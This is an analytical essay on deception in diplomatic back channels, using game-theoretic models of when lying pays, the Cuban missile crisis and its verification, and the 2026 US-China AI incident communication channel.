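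Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the later research similarly: a deceiver typically builds trust first, then destroys it by exploiting it. In their own model, the target knows that it faces an adversary but not whether that adversary has a secret source of information. The spy does not act on his information for a time so that he appears ignorant, and the target gradually becomes less careful. Kennedy's silence about the U-2 photographs in October 1962 worked in much the same way, though it lasted only six days.

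The political scientist Anne Sartori drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same future loss. She argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that a state caught bluffing finds it harder to get its way by talking in later disputes. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarises her point as the need to maintain a bargaining reputation, which makes threats credible. A state with such a reputation may admit that it will not fight over a minor issue so that others believe it about a major one. Her argument is compatible with Sobel's, since most messages in a valuable channel should be true, but an enemy will still lie once if the prize is large enough.

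Trust can also increase the temptation to lie. In *Trusting a Double Agent*, Grant (2021) models an agent who works for two rival intelligence organisations, and finds that greater trust by one of them makes the agent more inclined to turn against it. The agent wants an advantage, and can only get it at the expense of someone who trusts him. A head of government's position is different, but he faces a similar problem. The more the receiver trusts him, the more useful the channel is to him and the more he can gain by lying through it. If the channel's value and the gain from lying both double, he is no more likely to be honest than before.

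### Waiting for high stakes

Sobel explains why an enemy might wait, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod had earlier considered how long. His paper *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) is about resources for deception, such as double agents and cracked codes, that a government risks losing when it uses them. He illustrates the problem with a dice game. His figures match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop once, collecting three times the number on the die. Stopping at the first roll makes $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or better, which makes $8.25 on average. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays for too many rolls.

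Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, later applied the model to secret flaws in an enemy's computers, and noted that the same reasoning fits a double agent. They describe the resource with two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if he uses it. The owner sets a threshold and acts only when the stakes reach it. If q is the chance of that in any period, G the average gain when it happens, and w the weight he gives to next period compared with this one, the value of the resource is:

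V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

The first part covers periods when he uses the resource, collects the gain and may keep it for later. The second covers periods when he waits. Solving for V gives:

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

The owner then picks the threshold that makes V largest. Axelrod and Iliev let a die decide the stakes, set w at 0.9, and assume that stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is only 10%, the owner should act at once, whatever the stakes. If it is 100%, he should wait for a four or better. Greater stealth lowers the threshold. With persistence at 80%, the best threshold is three if stealth is 10%, but if stealth is also 80%, the owner should never wait.

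A few wars and crises matter far more than the rest, so Axelrod and Iliev make the six possible stakes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of the numbers on an ordinary die. Under their formula, if a lie would certainly destroy a back channel that would otherwise last forever, a deceiver facing the ordinary die's stakes should wait for a five. With the uneven stakes, he should pass up even the 16 and wait for the 32, which takes six periods on average. But if the channel has only an even chance of lasting from one period to the next, he should settle for an 8. A deceiver should therefore lie rarely and about something very important if his channel is durable, but sooner and about less if he expects to lose it anyway.

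A computer security academic objected on a University of Kent blog that the model requires users to guess probabilities and measure things nobody can measure. The criticism is fair and applies at least as strongly to diplomacy. Nobody in the Kremlin could have put a number on the persistence of Bolshakov's friendship with Robert Kennedy. The formula is better for comparing situations than for choosing a date. It also leaves out the value of a back channel to a government that tells the truth, whereas a secret flaw in a computer does nothing for its owner until he exploits it.

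### Private threats and private reassurances

Most research on crises concerns threats. Kurizaki accepts that a private threat is less credible than a public one, but argues that it can be just as compelling because both leaders have audiences at home. The other leader can give way quietly to a private threat, without the humiliation of complying with a public one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government would lose 10 by fighting, 8 by giving way in public, and 4 by giving way in private. It would lose nothing if it resisted and the threat turned out to be empty. It should then yield to a public threat only if it thinks the threat is at least 80% likely to be real, but 40% is enough for a private one. Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's boundary with Canada, which ended in 1903.

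In the example, a private bluff needs to be only half as convincing as a public one. Secrecy may also reduce the punishment for lying, because a leader who fell for a private lie can't complain about it without embarrassing himself.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a false reassurance, which is meant to keep the other side from acting. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that even statements that carry no direct penalty can change what adversaries believe about each other. In its model, a state that comes to see another as hostile may build up its arms, look for new allies or strike first. A government that does not mean a threat therefore has some reason not to make it, and this gives threats some credibility. A reassurance lacks this source of credibility because a listener who believes it puts off arming and does not look for allies, which is what a deceiver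 wants.

Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* comes closer to the problem of false reassurance. A strong state normally wants its opponent to know that it is strong, because that gets it a better deal. But if war comes anyway, it would rather the opponent had underestimated it, because it can then achieve tactical surprise. Slantchev finds that a strong state may therefore pretend to be weak while still bargaining. The American assurances to Iran in June 2025, if deceptive, had a similar purpose, although they hid the timing of an attack rather than American strength, which nobody in Tehran doubted.

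### How much a lie has to gain

To put the value of honest use back into the calculation, suppose that it is worth 1 unit a month to the sender, and that each later month counts for 0.9 of the one before. Next month is worth 0.9 today, the month after 0.81, and so on, so the channel's whole future is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 units.

If the receiver would discover a lie at once and close the channel, lying is worthwhile only if it gains the sender more than 9 compared with telling the truth. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, his expected loss halves, so the threshold falls to 4.5. If discovery is certain but takes three months, he keeps the channel for those months and loses only what comes after, which is worth about 6.6 today.

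| Situation | Working | The lie must gain more than |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver discovers it at once | 0.9/0.1 | 9 |
| Even chance of discovery at once | 0.5 × 9 | 4.5 |
| Certain discovery after three months | 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) | about 6.6 |
| Even chance of discovery after three months | 0.5 × 6.56 | about 3.3 |
| Discovery at once, but the sender leaves office in six months and does not care what follows | 9 × (1 − 0.9⁶) | about 4.2 |
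| Discovery at once, and the channel is worth 5 a month for three months because of a crisis | 5 × 2.44 + 6.56 | about 18.8 |

A guaranteed three-month delay in discovery reduces the liar's expected damage from being caught by only about a quarter, while a 50% chance of never being caught halves it. In this respect, a lie about missiles is less worthwhile than a lie about intentions, which may never be discovered.

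The results depend heavily on the sender's patience. The example uses a discount factor of 0.9 a month, so a unit a year from now is worth 0.28 today. Axelrod and Iliev apply 0.9 to a whole year. At that rate the channel's future would be worth about 113, and hardly any lie would leave the sender better off if the receiver was sure to discover it. A leader who fears for his survival this month may be much less patient than either figure implies.

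The threshold of 9 also comes from comparing lying now with never lying, but a deceiver can instead wait for a better opportunity. Suppose that each month there is a one-in-twenty chance of an opening worth 30. If he plans to lie when it comes, the channel is worth about 15.5 to him in the meantime. He should then pass up a lie worth 12 today, although an opportunist who expected no larger prize would tell it. The more patient deceiver therefore looks more honest, even on matters of some importance.

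### What forty true messages prove

The receiver sees only the messages. Suppose the receiver starts out 80% sure that the sender is honest, and the sender then passes on forty statements about small matters, all of which prove true. Whether the receiver should now trust the sender more depends on how likely a deceiver would have been to tell the truth about those matters too.

If a deceiver would also have told the truth forty times, because none of these matters was worth a lie, the messages are equally likely from either kind of sender. The receiver should therefore still be 80% sure, even after four hundred such messages.

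Now suppose that each message from a deceiver has a one in ten chance of being a lie that the receiver catches. The chance that a deceiver sends forty messages without being caught is 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 1.5%, while an honest sender is certain to do so. The odds that the sender is honest started at 4 to 1 and rise to about 270 to 1, so the receiver should be about 99.6% sure. If the chance per message were one in a hundred, the same forty messages would raise the receiver's confidence from 80% to only about 86%.

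The difference between 80% and 99.6% may decide whether the receiver acts. Suppose that the receiver gains 1 unit by relying on a true assurance and loses 10 by relying on a false one, and that the assurance is true only if the sender is honest. The receiver should rely on the assurance only if it is more than about 91% sure that the sender is honest. Although both receivers heard forty true statements, only the one that is 99.6% sure has good reason to accept the forty-first.

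Honesty on small matters therefore proves little about large ones, unless a deceiver would have been tempted to lie about the small ones too. A go-between who correctly reports the date of a summit or the mood of a foreign minister has not really been tested. Even a moderately important truth may prove little if a patient deceiver would have saved the channel for a larger lie. A record of honesty may also reassure leaders too much when the stakes become large, which is when Axelrod suggests they may tend to be overconfident about predicting their opponents.

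Two governments could test a channel by beginning with modest exchanges and raising the stakes in steps. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern in a repeated relationship where the uncertainty is the sender's, because he does not know how far the receiver's interests conflict with his own. If the possible conflict is large, the stakes increase over time. In the governments' case, the receiver would learn more from such steps than from forty easy messages, but only if each step tempted some deceivers to lie, since a deceiver who was waiting for the last step would pass all the others.

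In a footnote, Axelrod disagrees with the sociologist Erving Goffman's suggestion that it might be safest to believe nothing once the stakes are high enough. Axelrod argues that even then "something has to be trusted". A leader who ignores every assurance still has to act on some belief about what the other side is doing, and may reject a true message that would have ended the crisis.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

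The models assume a sender with a settled character and a long future, but leaders have neither. A president who is about to leave office has less to lose from a ruined channel, and the table shows how far this can lower the threshold. In the last month, a reputation has no future use, so a deceiver would lie. Everyone can foresee this, so there is no point in protecting a reputation the month before either, and so on back to the first meeting. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small amount of uncertainty about a player's real payoffs is enough to prevent this. If there is some chance that the sender really is honest, a deceiver gains by imitating an honest sender for most of the relationship, though less and less as the end approaches.

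*Le Bureau des Légendes*, a theoretical paper on double agents, reaches a more pessimistic result for people who serve two agencies at once. Such an agent lasts only while both employers' beliefs about him stay within certain limits, and in the model the arrangement always collapses eventually. Governments last longer than spies, so a leader who cares about his country after he leaves office should count the full 9 as a loss even in his last week, if his successor would inherit the distrust.

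Lies may also be improvised. Nobody had planned the one about Cuba when the Bolshakov channel opened. The sender's side of the theory still holds, because a leader who has been sincere for a year can make the same calculation when a large prize suddenly appears. The receiver's side has a bigger problem, because the 99.6% in the example assumes that the sender's character is fixed, while his interests can change. If an honest sender has a 2% chance each month of acquiring a reason to deceive, a receiver who was certain of him in January should be only about 78% sure by the next January, if nothing new has come to light.

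A government may send a false message without anyone weighing the gain from deception against the value of the channel. In a divided government, as perhaps in Pakistan over Kargil or in Moscow over Cienfuegos, the official who sends the assurance and the official who makes it false may never have consulted each other.

The assumption about stakes is also doubtful. Axelrod treats them as a matter of chance, outside the deceiver's control, and says so in a footnote. But in 1962 Khrushchev created the stakes himself when he sent the missiles, and the lie was part of the operation. A sender who can do this does not have to wait for the stakes to become high. Negotiators can also influence the stakes. Axelrod points out that they can sometimes divide a treaty into stages of similar importance, so that neither side has much more to gain from a surprise at one stage than at another.

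Finally, a government that starts a crisis may need a trusted channel to end it. In the table, this need raises the threshold from 9 to almost 19. It ought to have restrained Khrushchev, who had to persuade Kennedy in October that the missiles would leave. But he could also use letters, public broadcasts and his ambassador, and the Americans could watch from the air as the missiles left. A liar loses only the difference in usefulness between the channel he ruins and the next best one. If a replacement would be 70% as useful, the threshold in the first row falls from 9 to 2.7. That reduction disappears if the receiver blames the principal and distrusts all his messengers equally. The Kennedys went on talking to Dobrynin after they dropped Bolshakov, so the replacement seems to have worked.

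### What the models predict

If the models are roughly right, deliberate lies should be rare in a valuable channel, concern large matters, and tend to follow a run of accurate messages. They should come sooner when the sender expects to lose the channel anyway, through an election, a war or a broken relationship, and they should be more common when discovery is slow or unlikely. A government with several channels should be readier to lie through one it can replace. Axelrod adds a qualification about peacetime, which he credits to William Harris. If the risk of losing a resource builds up year by year and important events are far apart, its owner has a reason to use it on lesser matters, such as influencing the other side's defence spending.

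The Soviet assurances of September 1962 fit the theory fairly well. They followed more than a year of useful conversations, the Soviets had a great deal to gain, and the assurances had to be believed only until the missiles were ready. The American assurances of June 2025 fit in one respect, since they had to be believed for only a few days. But Trump had more than three years left in office, so the end of his term cannot explain them, and within months he wanted to negotiate with Iran again. Iranian officials became more suspicious, as the theory predicts, though they kept talking.

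The Soviet denial of October 1970 about missile crews near the Suez Canal is hard to explain. Moscow sent it through the Kissinger-Dobrynin channel, which both governments valued, and gained no obvious benefit that was worth risking the channel. Perhaps Soviet leaders correctly guessed that Kissinger would not punish them for lying. If so, being caught would have done them almost no harm, and even a small benefit would have made the lie worthwhile.

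That explanation is a little too easy, because anyone can rescue the models after the event by deciding that the gain must have been large or the penalty small. Testing them requires estimates made before anyone knows which messages were false. A historian with the full record of one channel could rank its messages by how much the sender stood to gain from a lie, and only then check them against the archives. The models would be less credible if the false messages were scattered evenly through the ranking or clustered in the first few months, if leaders often told trivial lies in channels they badly needed, or if receivers believed a sender just as readily after catching him in a lie.

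The list of famous lies cannot provide this test, because lies about small matters rarely get onto it.

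## Can the receiver tell a true private assurance from a false one?

A leader usually cannot tell a true private assurance from a false one by studying the words or the messenger. He has a better chance if the assurance concerns something large enough to photograph and he can look for it. The Americans found the missiles in Cuba this way in 1962, but not until almost six weeks after Dobrynin's first assurance.

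### Which messages leaders take seriously

Leaders evidently take private assurances seriously, although a false one is usually as easy to give as a true one. In May 1972 Nixon told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to rely on what Nixon said in their private channel and "not what anyone else tells him" (quoted in Framel 2023). *Assessing Credibility*, Framel's study of the Cuban missile crisis, finds that Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew the other might be bluffing but still gave private messages some credence.

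In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) measured the effect of such messages during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They used about 4,000 State Department documents, mostly telegrams, to track what Soviet officials said in private, and almost 11,000 translated broadcasts and press releases for what they said in public. They used about 3,700 White House documents to track how American officials interpreted both. From newspaper reports, they listed 91 hostile acts, most of which involved stopping or detaining military convoys. They labelled about 1,900 passages by hand, according to whether each expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or American concern about it, and trained a statistical model to label the rest. Then they compared the weekly totals.

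One more hostile act eventually raised the number of White House documents showing worry by 12% to 16% of the weekly average, depending on the model. One more private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5% to 8%. A public threat had no clear effect. Katagiri and Min think public statements are harder to interpret because they address several audiences at once.

This is good evidence that officials notice private messages, but weaker evidence that they believe them. One of the White House documents that Katagiri and Min quote only relays what Khrushchev said in a private conversation, so some of the effect may come from staff passing on telegrams. The study covers threats, and an official who takes a threat seriously out of caution may not be as ready to accept a reassurance. Katagiri and Min also did not examine whether the messages were true. If the results do extend to reassurances,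 officials take a false assurance more seriously when it is given in private than when it is given in public.

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence governments use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she examined more than 30,000 documents on British views of Nazi Germany and on American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She found that political leaders relied heavily on their impressions from personal meetings, including the other person's mood and tone of voice, while intelligence services mostly counted weapons.

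Personal impressions badly misled Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, he was satisfied that Hitler would not break a promise to him. Some colleagues pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. That winter, intelligence reports warned that Hitler was considering an attack on the West, but Chamberlain preferred the optimistic reports of his ambassador in Berlin, who trusted Hitler's personal assurances. He changed his mind only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939.

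Counting weapons did not work much better. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Reagan, however, came to believe that Soviet intentions had changed partly because of his private meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and most historians would probably say he was right.

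Yarhi-Milo deliberately avoids judging whose assessments were correct, so her cases cannot show which method is more reliable. They do suggest that a leader who trusts a private assurance may be hard to dissuade, and that his advisers may not try very hard. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, recalled that when he briefed the president he had to remember that Carter had "met with Brezhnev last week" and might understand him better than Turner did.

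Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that governments can use secret military operations to show rivals that they are determined. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, summarises their three reasons why a rival might believe the message: the operation uses resources that the government cannot recover, it risks escalation, and it could cause trouble at home. She finds the argument persuasive overall, but points out that open intervention usually takes more resources and carries more risk, so a rival might equally take secrecy as a sign of weakness.

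Of these reasons, only the risk of trouble at home applies easily to a private promise. It may have helped Khrushchev believe Robert Kennedy's assurance about the Jupiters, because a leak would have hurt the president. Khrushchev ran no comparable risk at home when he sent his own assurances in September.

### Judging the person who delivers it

Most people are poor at recognising lies by watching and listening. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without special equipment or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to assume that people were honest.

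If those rates applied to diplomacy, a messenger's apparent honesty should barely change a leader's confidence in an assurance. Suppose a leader starts out 80% sure that the assurance is true. A typical judge accepts 61% of truths but also 53% of lies, so the leader's confidence should rise only to 82% if the messenger seems honest and fall only to 77% if he seems dishonest. That impression of honesty would not be enough for a leader who needs to be 91% sure, like the receiver who risked 10 units to gain 1.

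Experience does not seem to help. In 19 studies that compared ordinary people with supposed experts, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, the experts did no better. People also judged a speaker more honest when they talked to him themselves than when they watched him talk to someone else. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed tended to look less honest, so even a truthful envoy in a crisis may be doubted. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 meta-analysis, offers one possible explanation for these poor results. It found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. Governments try to avoid sending people who seem incompetent on secret missions, so a lying envoy may not give that impression.

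Laboratory lies are not much like diplomatic ones, however. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other, whereas Robert Kennedy met Bolshakov dozens of times. Some earlier exposure to a speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%, so a long acquaintance might help more. But judges also seemed more inclined to believe familiar speakers.

#### The case for meeting face to face

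Some scholars of diplomacy are more hopeful. In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2013) argues that people can read each other's specific intentions in person, partly because the human brain has evolved to do so. He objects that theorists have dismissed personal meetings as cheap talk, although leaders and diplomats have long insisted that often nothing can replace them.

In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) propose four conditions to explain why some leaders form a bond when they meet and others do not. The leaders must be physically together, keep outsiders out, concentrate on the same thing, and share a mood. The main example of success is Reagan and Gorbachev, who met at four summits between 1985 and 1988. The example of failure is the 1961 Vienna summit, where Kennedy and Khrushchev learned something about each other's intentions but Kennedy came away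 feeling dominated.

A back channel can satisfy all four conditions even if one participant is lying. Holmes and Wheeler admit that research of this kind, including their own, has concentrated on good outcomes. They also describe Wheeler's idea that two leaders who bond closely enough will stop calculating the risk of betrayal by the other. Ending that calculation may have helped to end the Cold War, but a deceiver would also want his victim to stop considering the risk.

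Judging a messenger's sincerity is even less useful when the messenger does not know the truth. If Robert Kennedy could have read Dobrynin's mind on 4 September 1962, he would probably have found that the ambassador was sincere and knew nothing about any ballistic missiles.

Meeting the principal would avoid this problem, but it might not have helped in 1962. President Kennedy met Khrushchev only once, in Vienna, almost a year before Khrushchev decided to send the missiles. Kennedy also fooled Gromyko, a very experienced diplomat, in person in October 1962.

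A receiver can still learn something by asking the messenger how he knows. An envoy who is only repeating his instructions will struggle to answer questions about numbers and places, and Moscow had told its diplomats to add no details. But an honest ambassador may have been given just as little detail, so a vague answer is a good reason to check the claim but doesn't prove that it is a lie.

### Signals and indices

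The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, such as an ambassador's promise, is a statement or action whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, so a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest person can. An index, such as a photograph of a missile site, is evidence that the receiver believes the sender cannot easily fake, because it is closely connected with what the sender can do or intends to do. Many later writers, including Katagiri and Min, use "signal" for both.

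Whether something counts as an index depends on what the receiver believes, and those beliefs may be wrong. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of a leader who thinks governments start wars to distract discontented citizens. He will treat unrest in a rival country as an index of aggression, while a colleague who rejects the theory will not. A sender who learns what the receiver is watching can also try to manipulate it, for instance by building dummy missiles or staging a withdrawal.

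### How the Americans found the missiles

On 29 August 1962 a U-2 photographed at least eight anti-aircraft missile sites in western Cuba. The missiles could not reach the United States, but they raised the question of what Moscow might send next.

In a joint estimate of 19 September, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, the American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow could gain a considerable military advantage by putting medium-range ballistic missiles on the island but probably would not do so. They reasoned that this would depart from Soviet practice and involve much greater risks than Khrushchev had taken before. The precedent was weaker than they supposed, because it later emerged that the Soviet army had briefly stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany in 1959.

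Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later defended it by arguing that Khrushchev had made a mistake his analysts could not reasonably have predicted. He had a point, since the gamble failed. But the estimate described how a sensible Soviet leader would behave, and Khrushchev was privately assuring the Kennedys that he was behaving that way. The estimate and the assurances seemed to confirm each other, although neither contained direct evidence of what was at the sites.

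CIA director John McCone disagreed with his analysts. He had warned Kennedy in August that Moscow might be preparing to install ballistic missiles. He could see no reason for it to send so many anti-aircraft missiles except to keep U-2s away from something more important. McCone was on his honeymoon in France when the analysts completed the estimate. He argued with them by cable, but his deputy did not pass the cables on to the White House.

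McCone was right, and he had reasoned from an index, the anti-aircraft missiles, while the analysts relied on their view of Soviet habits. This is nearly the reverse of the usual pattern in Yarhi-Milo's cases, although she studied judgements of long-term intentions, not predictions about a particular weapon. His success deserves limited weight because he had no direct evidence of ballistic missiles and already took a dark view of Soviet intentions. Someone who always expects deception will catch more lies but also reject more true assurances.

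#### The gap in the flights

A U-2 could have settled the argument by flying over the right part of western Cuba, but none did between 29 August and 14 October. On 9 September China shot down a U-2 with a Taiwanese pilot, shortly after an American one had strayed over Soviet territory. Rusk worried about the diplomatic consequences of losing a U-2 over Cuba. On 10 September officials agreed to replace long flights across the island with shorter ones that mostly avoided the anti-aircraft missiles. Bad weather then delayed the shorter flights.

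The Soviet assurances may have made this caution seem less dangerous, but the officials had reasons for it unrelated to Bolshakov or Dobrynin.

Reports from people in Cuba filled part of the gap. Refugees had described missiles before any arrived, so analysts had learned to discount such stories. A more convincing witness saw a convoy with long trailers on 12 September, but his report did not reach Washington until the 21st. By early October several reports pointed to an area near San Cristóbal, west of Havana, and on 9 October officials approved a flight over it. Clouds then delayed the flight while the Air Force took over the missions from the CIA.

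Major Richard Heyser finally made the flight on 14 October and spent only a few minutes over Cuba. Analysts in Washington identified medium-range missiles in his photographs the following afternoon. Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of the 16th.

#### What Penkovsky's manuals added

The analysts used documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel who had spied for the United States and Britain since April 1961. He had never reported the deployment to Cuba, but he had passed on manuals describing the missile and how crews operated it in the field. The analysts could probably have identified the missile without him, because they also had photographs of it from parades in Moscow and could compare its length with that of the long objects they saw in Cuba. The manuals were more useful for judging how far along the sites were and how soon the crews could fire.

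A manual from a spy is an index only if the other side has not planted it. In this case, the photographs of launch sites in Cuba matched the manual. Soviet officers could have forged a manual, but they would also have had to build fake launch sites to make the photographs match it.

Neither Heyser's photographs nor those from later flights showed a nuclear warhead, so Kennedy's advisers had to assume that the warheads had arrived. American analysts also badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island, which was about 42,000. Photographs could not have shown whether Khrushchev meant to keep his promise to leave Berlin alone until after the elections.

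### How the Americans checked the withdrawal

Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would remove the weapons and agreed to let United Nations representatives verify the removal. Verification means checking the content of a message against evidence the sender does not control. Inspectors in Cuba could have done this fairly directly, but Castro, whom Khrushchev had not consulted, refused to admit them. U Thant went to Havana on 30 October but could not change Castro's mind.

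The first check came from American aerial photographs taken on 1 November, which showed Soviet crews dismantling the missile sites. Kennedy announced this the next day. But the photographs did not prove that the missiles were leaving Cuba, because they could have been hidden in caves nearby.

American and Soviet negotiators agreed to count the missiles at sea. Soviet ships carried them on deck, and American ships and aircraft came close enough to photograph them. Some crews pulled back the covers so the photographers could see what was underneath. The ships left Cuba between 5 and 9 November with 42 missiles, the number Moscow had declared.

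The count at sea matched the 42 missiles Moscow had declared, which was reassuring, but the Americans had not established the total for themselves. Their aircraft had located only 33 of the missiles in Cuba. If Moscow had brought 50, declared 42 and hidden the rest, an accurate count at sea would not have revealed the other eight. Continued flights over the island made this unlikely but could not rule it out, and rumours about missiles in Cuban caves troubled the administration into 1963.

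Khrushchev let the Americans inspect the ships carrying his missiles home, which gave Kennedy much better evidence than another private promise would have. The inspections humiliated the Soviet crews and would have been very hard to stage without actually sending the missiles home. Kennedy still kept the naval blockade in place until 20 November, when Khrushchev also agreed to withdraw his Il-28 bombers from Cuba. The last bombers left on 6 December, after crews had opened the crates on deck for American photographers.

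Nobody checked the warheads in the same way. The warheads for the medium-range missiles left in early November on a ship that the Americans did not inspect. Moscow had also sent about a hundred smaller nuclear weapons, mostly for use against an invasion, and kept them on the island until 1 December. Washington did not know they were there. Former Soviet officers disclosed them at a conference in Havana in 1992. The withdrawal was genuine, but for more than a month after Khrushchev promised to remove the weapons that Kennedy called offensive, the Americans were checking it against a list that left out the smaller weapons.

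### What the 1963 hotline secured

The slow messages of October 1962 helped persuade both governments to set up the hotline. The agreement of June 1963 provided for a telegraph circuit between Washington and Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each government agreed to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

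The agreement also provided for encryption. The machines at each end used matching tapes of random characters, so a message that decrypted into sensible text had almost certainly come from the other government's terminal. This gave the receiver a good measure of authentication, which is proof that a message came from its stated sender and was not altered on the way. Authentication does not show that the message is true, and the agreement did not require either government to tell the truth or provide evidence for its claims.

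A hotline might have prevented some of the confusion of October 1962. If Khrushchev could have sent his terms directly, Kennedy's advisers would have had less reason to treat a lunch with Feklisov as an offer from him. But nobody doubted who had sent the letter of 28 September that helped to divert attention to Berlin, so a hotline would only have delivered it faster.

### How long the checks took

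The analysts took about a day to find the missiles after they received the film. Most of the time between a claim and its verification was spent on things other than analyzing film.

| Claim | What tested it | Time from claim to check |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons in Cuba were for defence (4 September 1962) | U-2 photographs, which analysts read on 15 October | 41 days |
| Soviet crews would dismantle the missile sites (28 October) | Aerial photographs taken on 1 November | 4 days |
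| The missiles would go home (28 October) | Photographs of ships that left by 9 November | 12 days |
| The bombers would go home (20 November) | Photographs of ships that left by 6 December | 16 days |
| The warheads would go home (implied on 28 October) | Nothing at the time; later Soviet records and testimony | Decades |
| Hitler's aims were limited (September 1938) | The invasion of Czechoslovakia in March 1939 | 6 months |

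The Americans could check the promises to withdraw weapons more quickly partly because they knew where to look and because Moscow wanted them to see the result. Much of the time shown in those rows was spent moving the weapons. In September the Soviet government was hiding them, and 35 of the 41 days passed before American officials approved the right flight. Flying the mission and reading the film took the other six. Collecting the manuals added nothing to the delay, because that work had begun eighteen months earlier for other purposes.

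Officials could have shortened the gap by sending a U-2 over San Cristóbal sooner, but an immediate flight would probably have found nothing. The first ballistic missiles reached Cuba about 8 September, and crews still had to move them to the sites. A clear photograph from 5 September would have shown empty fields and seemed to support what Dobrynin had said the day before. A photograph shows only whether a site was empty on the day of the flight, so the receiver has to keep checking for as long as he relies on the assurance.

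Khrushchev wanted to keep the missiles secret until after the American elections on 6 November, 63 days after Dobrynin's assurance, but the secret lasted 41 of those days.

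## What could a government lie about over the US and Chinese AI incident channel?

A government could use the AI incident channel to claim that it has shut down a system that is still running, to describe a deliberate attack as an accident, or to invent an incident to frighten its rival. No government is known to have done any of this, and the two governments were still setting up the channel in November 2026.

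Both governments announced the channel, which makes it more like a hotline than a back channel such as Bolshakov's. But its alerts would probably be confidential, so outsiders who knew an alert was false would have no chance to say so.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and China Daily reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". The governments later agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it did not take place. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years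 without official talks on AI.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the Geneva talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised discussion of security risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the talks lapsed after the change of American administration mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run them. That may be right, but a new president with different priorities might have dropped better-staffed talks too. Biden and Xi did reach one understanding on AI later in 2024, affirming in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

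Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's commerce ministry said the first conversation took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

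Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On its last day, 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which included one. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement the next day, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions both parts: a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents.

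*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. The American text describes a channel for "SI incidents" and another exchange "by November", while the Chinese text has "AI incidents" and "in November". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and does not imply anything smarter than people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. Either the White House overstated what Xi had accepted, or the Chinese government saw no need to use the term in its own text. The difference is trivial, but governments that describe their agreement differently on its first day may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

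The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the new arrangement followed the narrower American approach to AI governance. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue and other channels, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

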